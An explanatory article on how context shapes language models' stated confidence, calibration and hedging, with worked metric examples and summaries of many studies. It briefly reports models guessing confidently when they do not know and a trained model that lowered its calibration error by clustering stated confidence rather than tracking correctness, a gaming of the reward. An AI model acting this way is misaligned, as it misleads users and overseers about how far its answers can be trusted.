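# How prompts and in-context examples change confidence, calibration and hedging in language models

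## Confidence, calibration and what it means to condition a model through its context

A language model's confidence is the degree of certainty it attaches to an answer. It can be a probability inside the model, a number the model writes on request, or a choice of words such as "probably". A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Both confidence and calibration can change with the rest of the text the model receives, including worked examples, instructions, roles, irrelevant passages and earlier turns of a conversation. Any of these can change the model's confidence, with or without changing its accuracy. This matters because people and software use confidence to decide which answers to accept, which to check, and which questions to pass to a stronger model or a person.

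### One frozen model, many contexts

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a sequence into probabilities. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them.

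The sequence has a maximum length, the context window, and anything inside the window can affect the next token. Let q be a question, a an answer made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, and c everything else that precedes the answer. The probability of the answer is then a product:

P(a | c, q) = P(a₁ | c, q) × P(a₂ | c, q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | c, q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The same weights produce every factor. If a researcher holds the question q fixed and changes the context c, the probabilities can change, although the model learns nothing that lasts beyond the conversation. Changing a model's behaviour through the text it receives, without changing its weights, is called in-context conditioning. Behavioural drift is a systematic change in how a model answers a fixed question as its context grows or changes.

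The context c can take several forms. A demonstration is a question with its answer, which the prompt's writer places before the real question. A prompt with k demonstrations is called a k-shot prompt. A system prompt is text at the start of the context, usually written by an application's developer, that gives the model instructions or a role. In a chat, software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into a single sequence, with special markers to show where each turn begins. At the tenth turn, the model therefore conditions on its nine earlier replies as well as on what the user wrote. Training may have taught the model to treat a system prompt differently from a user's message, but it receives both as tokens in the same context window.

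How a model reacts to context depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it treats a list of questions and answers as a document to continue. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and chat, and this training also affects its calibration.

### Three readings of confidence

Suppose an instruction-tuned model is asked which planet has the most known moons, (A) Jupiter, (B) Saturn, (C) Uranus or (D) Neptune, and correctly picks B. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities might find a probability of 0.71 on the token "B" at the point where the answer begins, which is the model's answer-probability confidence. If the researcher also asks for a percentage, the model might write "95%", which is its stated confidence, or what many papers call verbalized confidence. If the researcher asks the question in plain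 conversation, without requesting a number, the model might reply, "I believe it's Saturn, though astronomers keep finding new moons." Wording that weakens a claim, such as "I believe", is called hedging. A word that strengthens a claim, such as "definitely", is called a booster.

All three could come from one model on one question, and nothing forces them to agree. The probability 0.71 belongs to a token, and a likely token is a different thing from a true claim. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, illustrated this with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows": every word follows naturally from the ones before it, so the token probabilities are high, and the sentence is false. Many commercial services also withhold token probabilities, which was one reason why Xiong and colleagues turned to asking models for their confidence in words. (Another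 workaround is to ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.)

Written reasoning makes answer probabilities even harder to interpret. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to compare these probabilities with stated confidence, using prompts that told the models to reason step by step first. But a model conditions its answer on its own reasoning, so once it has written a phrase like "therefore the answer should be C", the final token is almost certain to be C, whatever doubts came earlier. On the three models where the comparison was possible (GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1), stated confidence and token probabilities had similar calibration errors, with stated confidence often slightly better. Because the reasoning biases the token probabilities, as the researchers point out, this is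 weak evidence that the two measures agree in general.

A stated confidence such as "95%" is itself generated text, and nothing in the generation process enforces the rules of probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions, where the total should be 100%. It used three methods: the probability of the word "True" as a verdict on a proposed answer, a stated percentage, and confidence expressed in words. Averaged across models, the totals ran from roughly 135% to 315%, depending on the method and on whether the user or the model had supplied the answer, so different measures of confidence can share an error.

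Hedging is the hardest of the three to score because words have no natural scale. In 54 cases, the models that Michael and colleagues tested wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of a usable answer. The team found these cases promising for human users but had no rule for scoring them and left them out.

### Measuring calibration on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives a confidence for each answer. Each answer's outcome is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

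| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Here, mean confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is +0.10.

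Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the gap. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and taking the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. With ten bins of equal width, the three confidence values in the table fall into three separate bins. The four answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.75, a difference of 0.15. The four at 0.7 have an accuracy of 0.50, a difference of 0.20. The two at 0.3 also have an accuracy of 0.50, so the model was underconfident there, again by 0.20. ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18. Because ECE has no sign, it doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

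The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of the last column, 2.58 / 10 = 0.258. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.6 and the model reports p, the expected score is 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is smallest at p = 0.6.

AUROC measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 5, and the other 8 are ties. AUROC is therefore (11 + 8/2) / 24 = 0.625, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

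Replacing every confidence in the table with 0.60, the model's overall accuracy, makes the gap zero. ECE is also zero, because all ten answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. But all 24 pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, and the confidence doesn't indicate which answers to trust. The second row below shows this case. The third row shows the result of instead raising the four answers at 0.9 to 1.0 and lowering the two at 0.3 to 0.1.

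| Confidence assigned | Mean | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table of ten answers | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.18 | 0.258 | 0.625 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| Extremes pushed outwards | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.26 | 0.298 | 0.625 |

The constant even gets a better Brier score than the original confidences. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and the original confidences lost more through miscalibration than they gained from their slight ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

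Real models come close to giving every answer the same confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task of guessing authors' ages. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2, which leaves almost no room for information about individual answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were on average more confident when they were wrong. Training can also improve ECE without improving AUROC. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracted the squared difference between confidence and outcome. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, because the model shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used numbers until the average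 matched its accuracy.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

The ten answers show why "more confident", "overconfident" and "worse calibrated" are separate claims about a model. Papers on prompts often report that some context "makes the model more confident", and readers tend to take this to mean one of the other two.

Higher confidence means only that mean confidence went up. Suppose a few demonstrations raise mean confidence from 0.70 to 0.80 and accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80. The model is now more confident but no longer overconfident, because its mean confidence equals its accuracy.

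A model becomes more overconfident when the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows, which can happen even if its confidence doesn't change. If an irrelevant paragraph in the prompt makes the model miss two of the six questions it had answered correctly, but doesn't change its stated confidence, accuracy drops from 0.60 to 0.40 and the gap triples from +0.10 to +0.30.

Calibration is worse when confidence matches outcomes less well, whether it is too high or too low. Pushing the highest and lowest confidence values further apart raises ECE from 0.18 to 0.26 without changing mean confidence or its gap from accuracy. If a model is underconfident, higher confidence can improve its calibration.

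Less hedging is a change in wording. An instruction to write directly may remove "I believe" from the answer about Saturn while the token probability stays at 0.71 and the stated confidence at 95%. A human reader will probably take the new answer as more certain, but measurement is needed to tell whether anything else in the model changed.

### Where models stand before anyone changes the context

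Every measurement of a model's confidence includes the context of some prompt. The best available starting point is therefore a set of results from plain prompts that were the same for all models.

Michael and colleagues preregistered their main analyses and ran 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their chosen answers and got 79% right. The models also showed the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists have known in people since the 1970s, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

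That comparison across tests was post hoc, and the tests differ in more than difficulty, so the team also built LifeEval, which varies difficulty within a single task. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables supply the real probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, compared with a real figure of 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, compared with 92.0%.

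The likely explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence, so confidence ends up too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. The researchers measured this by regressing the gap between confidence and accuracy on difficulty. The slope is 0 if confidence tracks accuracy perfectly, and about 1 if a model states the same confidence at every difficulty level while its guesses stay near the best possible. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 0.17. The six chat models averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 reached 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

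The same shift in confidence can therefore worsen or improve calibration. Adding ten points of confidence to every LifeEval answer would widen the gap at the one-year margin from about +25 to +35 points, but shrink the gap at the 20-year margin from −11.5 to −1.5. A context that makes a task easier or harder will also tend to move the gap, even if it doesn't directly affect confidence.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including somewhat newer ones, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions fall into four groups: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of a specific word from a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower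 is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367 although it answered 55% of the questions correctly.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got about 69% of the questions right, but their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213, so accuracy alone did not determine the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four groups of questions.

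The results on the unknowable questions are somewhat suspect. The stronger models tended to state 25% there, although they were right far more than a quarter of the time. The prompt included the line "25 means you are guessing randomly among the 4 options". It seems plausible that the models were partly repeating this label, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues themselves caution that stated probabilities may reflect the prompt's framing.

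The best current figures for the leading models of late 2026 measure whether a model answers when it does not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a factual quiz. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the current version's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is the rate at which the model guesses when it lacks the answer, and it is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong overall.

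The rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort. Here too, a model can know many of the answers and still often guess wrongly when it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the quiz (right answers minus wrong ones), 67, with 79% accuracy. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the questions it failed to get right.

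The rate also varies within a single model. When Gemini 4 Carbon cannot answer a question correctly, it guesses 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and that reasoning is also part of its context.

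## How a shift in confidence is measured and compared

To find out whether a context changes a model's confidence, researchers usually ask the same questions under two contexts and compare the results. Let C₁ and A₁ be mean confidence and accuracy under the first context, and C₂ and A₂ the same quantities under the second. The overconfidence gap then changes by

(C₂ − A₂) − (C₁ − A₁) = (C₂ − C₁) − (A₂ − A₁)

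In words, the change in the gap equals the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy.

Suppose that demonstrations raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 70% and its mean confidence from 70% to 90%. The model is now better at the task but more overconfident, because the gap between its mean confidence and accuracy has grown from 10 to 20 points. The gap would also grow to 20 points if an irrelevant passage instead lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% and left mean confidence at 70%.

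| Context | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| With demonstrations | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| With an irrelevant passage | 50% | 70% | +20 |

If a study reports only the gap, readers can't tell whether confidence rose too far, as it did with the demonstrations, or should have fallen and didn't, as with the irrelevant passage.

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by fixing the answers as well as the questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* did this by showing a model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. Because the answers are identical, accuracy can't change, so any shift in confidence also shifts the gap between confidence and accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probability of "True"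 was on average 16.4 points higher when the answer was in the model's own turn, but ECE rose by only 0.002. ECE may barely change if an upward shift reduces underconfidence on some answers and increases overconfidence on others.

### Splitting ECE into two parts

ECE becomes easier to compare across contexts after a split into an overconfident and an underconfident part. For each bin b, let w be its share of the answers, c its mean confidence and a its accuracy. Then define

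O = sum over bins of w × max(c − a, 0)

U = sum over bins of w × max(a − c, 0)

O is the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence is too high, and U is the part from bins where it is too low. ECE is O + U, and the overconfidence gap is O − U. In the earlier example of ten answers, O was 0.14 and U was 0.04, so ECE was 0.18 and the gap was 0.10.

O can never exceed 1 minus accuracy. The proof takes three steps:

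1. Confidence is at most 1, so c − a ≤ 1 − a in every bin.
2. Accuracy is also at most 1, so 1 − a is never negative, and therefore max(c − a, 0) ≤ 1 − a.
3. Multiplying by w and adding up the bins gives O ≤ 1 − A, because the shares w add up to 1 and the weighted average of the bins' accuracies is the overall accuracy A.

The model reaches the bound if it states 100% confidence for every answer. By the same reasoning, U can't exceed A. If a paper reports an ECE larger than 1 minus accuracy, at least some of that error must be underconfidence.

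The bound matters whenever a context changes accuracy. Suppose a model gets 95% of its answers right and always states 100% confidence. Its ECE is 0.05, the most overconfidence that its accuracy allows. A harder context then lowers accuracy to 70%, and the model always states 85%. ECE triples to 0.15, although the model has become more cautious and its ECE is only half of the possible maximum of 0.30. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also warns that when accuracy is high, a model that is always very confident can get a deceptively low ECE.

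### Bins and small samples

With a single bin, ECE is the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Even with several bins, opposite errors can cancel out within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. For example, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 might hold 50 answers at 0.81 confidence, of which 92% are right, and 50 at 0.89, of which 78% are right. Confidence is 11 points too low in the first group and 11 points too high in the second, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to ECE.

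Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, showed how much the choice of bins can affect the ECE calculated from stated confidence. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, all calculated from the same answers and confidence values. GPT-5.2 mostly reports a few round numbers, so shifting a bin edge past one of them moves a large share of the answers into a different bin.

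The type of bin matters too. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same length, while equal-mass bins each hold about the same number of answers. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, ECE was 0.115 with ten equal-width bins and 0.078 with ten equal-mass bins. This choice can nearly erase an effect. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, the model's ECE fell by 0.033 with equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 with equal-mass bins. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with falls of 0.028 and 0.003. (Their case for the shorter scale rests mainly on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't depend on these bins.)

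Small samples inflate ECE. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds 20 answers, each with an 80% chance of being right. The observed accuracy will rarely be exactly 80%, and because ECE takes the absolute difference, deviations in either direction count as error. For a bin of n answers with true accuracy p, the expected difference is roughly √(2p(1 − p) / (πn)). At p = 0.8, this is about 0.07 for 20 answers and 0.02 for 200. Two hundred questions spread over ten bins leave about 20 in each, so even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE well above zero.

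Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a million samples of 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, using confidence values modelled on those of an image classifier. ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large even though the model was perfectly calibrated. They found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so a comparison between two contexts can understate an improvement, because the bias adds more to the ECE of the better-calibrated one. A context that only spreads confidence over more bins can also raise measured ECE, since each bin then holds fewer answers.

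Several corrections exist. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of ECE that squares the errors, that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size. Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal-mass bins with either a formula that estimates and subtracts the bias or their "sweep" method, which starts with few bins and adds more as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies the sweep to language models. Stated confidence is harder to bin this way, because if half of a model's answers carry exactly "95", no rule can divide them into equal-mass bins without separating identical values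 arbitrarily.

### Which answers count

In multiple-choice tests, researchers can score a model's confidence in only the option it chose or in every option. These methods give different results from the same probabilities. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, gives its choice a probability of 0.90 each time, divides the remaining 0.10 equally among the other three options, and gets 70 questions right. Scoring only the chosen answers gives a gap of +0.20 and an ECE of 0.20.

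Scoring every option adds 300 probabilities of about 0.033. These options are correct 30 times, or 10% of the time, so the model was underconfident in them by about 0.067. ECE is now 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.10, half its previous value. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is zero under any context, provided the four probabilities add up to 1, because mean confidence per option is then 0.25, which matches the quarter of options that are correct.

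That restriction doesn't apply if the model rates each option separately, as when *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* asked for percentages. With every option scored, the "accuracy" in the bound is always 25%, so O can reach 0.75. The instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had an ECE of 0.713, close to that maximum. If only the chosen answers counted, an overconfident model that got most of them right couldn't have an ECE this high, so figures from the two methods aren't comparable.

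Refusals and unreadable replies can also create a shift in measured confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60% accuracy and 70% mean confidence. A new context then makes it refuse 20 of them. It had answered five of those 20 correctly, and its mean confidence across the 20 was 50%. Its answers and confidence values for the other 80 questions stay the same. Accuracy on those 80 is 68.75% and mean confidence is 75%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.25 and calibration appears to improve.

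Context can affect how often a model refuses to answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to guess the writers' ages in 15 sessions, 12 of which used the prompt saying the texts were from a community-college biology final. That left 63 scored answers for that prompt, compared with 120 for the prompt without that information.

Studies usually handle missing answers by comparing only the questions that the model answered in both contexts. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) follows this rule. It excludes a reply without a readable confidence value only from analyses that need one, and it doesn't fill in missing values. The result applies only to questions answered in both contexts, so readers also need the refusal rates.

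No comparison is safe if too many replies are missing. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained one copy of Gemma 3 4B to state useful confidence values and a control copy on shuffled values. On 498 multiple-choice questions, software could read 470 of the first copy's replies but only 66 of the control's. Among the readable replies, accuracy was 77.4% for the first copy and 56.1% for the control. But the control's accuracy on all 498 questions could be anywhere from about 7%, if all its unreadable replies were wrong, to about 94%, if they were all right. Cacioli acknowledges that the low number of readable replies prevents a fully controlled comparison.

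### Telling a shift from chance

Both contexts use the same questions, so the analysis should compare each question's results across the two contexts. This pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being much harder than others. The right statistical test depends on the measure.

ECE and AUROC are calculated over a whole set of answers, so researchers can't test per-question differences in them. They can use a paired bootstrap instead. This method draws questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and keeps each question's answers from both contexts together. The researcher calculates ECE under each context, records the difference, and repeats the process, often 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the differences forms a confidence interval, and an interval that excludes zero indicates a real shift. The bootstrap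 measures random variation but doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE, because each resampled set has the same small bins.

Stated confidence and squared error have a value for every question, so many studies compare them across contexts with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the per-question differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones hold more of the high ranks. The usual version ignores differences of zero, so if a model often repeats the same number under both contexts, a significant result may come from the few questions on which the number changed. Studies should therefore report the average size of the shift alongside the p-value.

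The test also has little power if each dataset supplies only one pair of scores. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared four confidence methods on six datasets. Six differences can have 64 patterns of plus and minus signs, and in only two are all the signs the same, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64 (about 0.031). For the smaller models, agreement between models had an ECE about 0.2 lower than stated confidence and was lower on all six datasets, but the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.1875. Testing individual questions would have given more power.

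McNemar's test is the standard choice for changes in accuracy. It uses only the questions whose outcome changed. If b questions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). Suppose accuracy on 100 questions rises from 60% to 70%. If 15 answers became right and 5 became wrong, the statistic is 5.0 and the p-value is about 0.03. If 35 became right and 25 became wrong, the gain is the same, but the statistic is 1.67 and the p-value is about 0.20. In the second case, the context changed many answers in both directions, so the net gain could easily be due to chance.

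*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses McNemar's test because the same 164 programming problems appear under all 27 prompt conditions. In the simulations of *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the standard version of the test and the paired bootstrap both detected real differences about as often as theory predicts, while the exact version was slightly more conservative. The paper recommends the bootstrap for graded scores, which would include confidence. When the gap between confidence and accuracy changes, McNemar's test can assess only the change in accuracy.

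With many models and questions, researchers can fit a mixed-effects regression:

confidence = baseline + context effect + question effect + model effect + noise

The context effect is the quantity of interest. Treating questions and models as random effects assumes they are samples from larger populations, so the result can apply to questions and models outside the study. Replacing confidence on the left side of the equation with confidence minus outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) turns the context effect into the change in the overconfidence gap.

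Published versions differ in what they treat as random. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), which analysed confidence ratings from three models, used a random effect for each item but estimated each model separately, which is sensible because three models provide little information about the population of models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) treated its ten models as random. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) included random effects for both models and prompts, and warns against reading the leftover noise as pure variation between repeated runs. In a simple statistical model like the one above, the noise term also absorbs any tendency of a context to affect some language models more than others. If the language models react in opposite directions, the average context effect may be close to zero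 and describe none of them. A random slope addresses this by letting the context effect vary by language model.

Answers from one session aren't independent. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* asked models to match three texts to three authors, so one wrong match forces another. It therefore tested scores against chance by session, because treating every answer as independent would have overstated the evidence. Running many tests also creates a problem, since twenty comparisons at the 5% level should produce about one false positive. *FutureBench* (2026), which studies conflicts between a model's knowledge and the text in its prompt, names one comparison as its primary test and labels the rest exploratory.

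None of these tests measures how much a model's answers and confidence vary when the prompt stays the same. Token choice is partly random, so asking the same question twice may give different answers and confidence values. Repeated runs in fresh contexts measure this noise. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) used repeated runs to check whether changing positions in the prompt flipped more answers than repetition alone did.

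*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) compared five-turn conversations with a control that asked the same question five times in fresh contexts. Between the first and last answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 points in the conversations and 0.4 points in the control. This suggests that the conversation itself lowered the model's confidence, although there were only 15 questions.

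In the control, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE fell from 0.327 on the first fresh run to 0.005 on the fifth. Fresh runs share no memory, so their order can't affect the model's answers. With so few questions, noise or inconsistent scoring is a more likely explanation than Harshavardhan's interpretation that the model naturally improves with repetition.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token each time, removes most of the randomness from its answers. The result still depends on the one wording used for each context. Testing several paraphrases of each context would show whether the context itself or its wording caused the shift.

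### Confidence that starts near the top

If a model already states 95% confidence, its confidence can rise by at most 5 percentage points. Many models have similarly little room to increase. When Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and even the wrong answers clustered at high values. In Cacioli's tests on trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, but its accuracy was 57.2%.

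Larger models also give only a few distinct confidence scores. The six main models that Dai and Wang tested used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers covered 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on about 79% of those.

This clustering hides upward shifts more than downward ones. Suppose a context multiplies a model's internal odds of being right by e, or about 2.7. A probability of 50% then becomes 73%, while a probability of 95% becomes only 98%. If the model tends to report multiples of five, it may write "95" both times. Dividing the odds by e instead would lower 95% to about 87%, which the model might report as 85 or 90. So if stated confidence doesn't rise, that is weak evidence that the context doesn't raise the model's internal confidence. Answer probabilities,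 where available, can reveal smaller shifts, especially when converted to log-odds, which have no upper limit. Harder questions also help if they lower the model's starting confidence.

Models differ in the confidence numbers they tend to give. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, mean stated confidence ranged from 62.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within each of the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with correctness, with correlations between −0.27 and +0.12. Stated confidence indicated which model had produced an answer better than it indicated whether the answer was correct. The study used only three texts on one topic, so these results may not hold for ordinary factual questions.

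Pooling answers from several models can make confidence appear to shift when no model's confidence has changed. If two models always state 62% and 88% and contribute equally, their pooled mean is 75%. If a new context makes the first model refuse so often that it supplies only a third of the answers, the pooled mean rises to about 79%, although both models still state the same confidence. It is safer to calculate each model's shift separately and then average the shifts.

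### Turning hedges into numbers

The simplest way to score hedging is to count the hedges and boosters in a text using a word list. The counts show whether the wording changed but don't give a probability. This method also misses unusual phrases and can misclassify negated ones. For example, "not certain" contains a booster but works as a hedge.

In a second method, the model chooses from a fixed set of expressions, each with an assigned value. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used seven categories from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly from 0 to 1, so that "high" counts as 0.83. The spacing is the researchers' assumption, so a model that is right 95% of the time when it chooses "high" would look underconfident. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead puts the probabilities in the prompt, with ten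 categories from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). This defines each expression for the model, but makes the result less informative about what the words mean in ordinary use.

The size of the steps matters when comparing measures. On a verbal scale with seven categories, moving up one category adds 0.17. In the experiment that placed the same answers in the model's turn or the user's, confidence rose by an average of 0.268 on the verbal scale and 0.181 on the percentage scale. The verbal increase equals about 1.6 categories, and its value would have been different if the categories had been spaced differently. The larger verbal increase is therefore not enough to conclude that the context affects words more than numbers.

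For free text, human raters or model judges can read a whole answer and estimate how confident it sounds. Readers often disagree about this, and a single average hides their disagreement. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each answer's wording by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α / (α + β), is the typical perceived confidence, and the sum α + β measures how closely readers agree. For example, Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but their standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.04, so readers agree much more about the second.

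To score individual hedges, Yeh and colleagues had a language model insert each one into unverifiable statements, which should stop raters from relying on their own knowledge of the facts. Several model judges rated the confidence of each sentence three times, and the researchers fitted a Beta distribution to the ratings. This method accounts for context better than a word list does. But because models rated these hedges, the spread describes disagreement among models, which may differ from disagreement among people.

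### Judges that react to hedges

Many studies use a language model to judge whether a free-text answer is right. If hedging affects that judgment, a change in wording will look like a change in accuracy.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added common hedges or boosters without changing the content, and people checked the results. Five models then judged each version against a reference answer. The table shows how often the models judged GPT-4's correct answers to be correct.

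| Judge | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Most model judges penalised hedges, and boosters usually had a smaller effect. GPT-4-turbo, however, was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers from GPT-4, whether right or wrong. The effect also varied with the source of the answers. Hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19 points on correct answers from GPT-4, but by 6.6 points on correct answers from Bing's chatbot. Human judges barely reacted to either hedges or boosters. On 100 answers of each type, their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and for those with boosters, and 87.0% for hedged ones.

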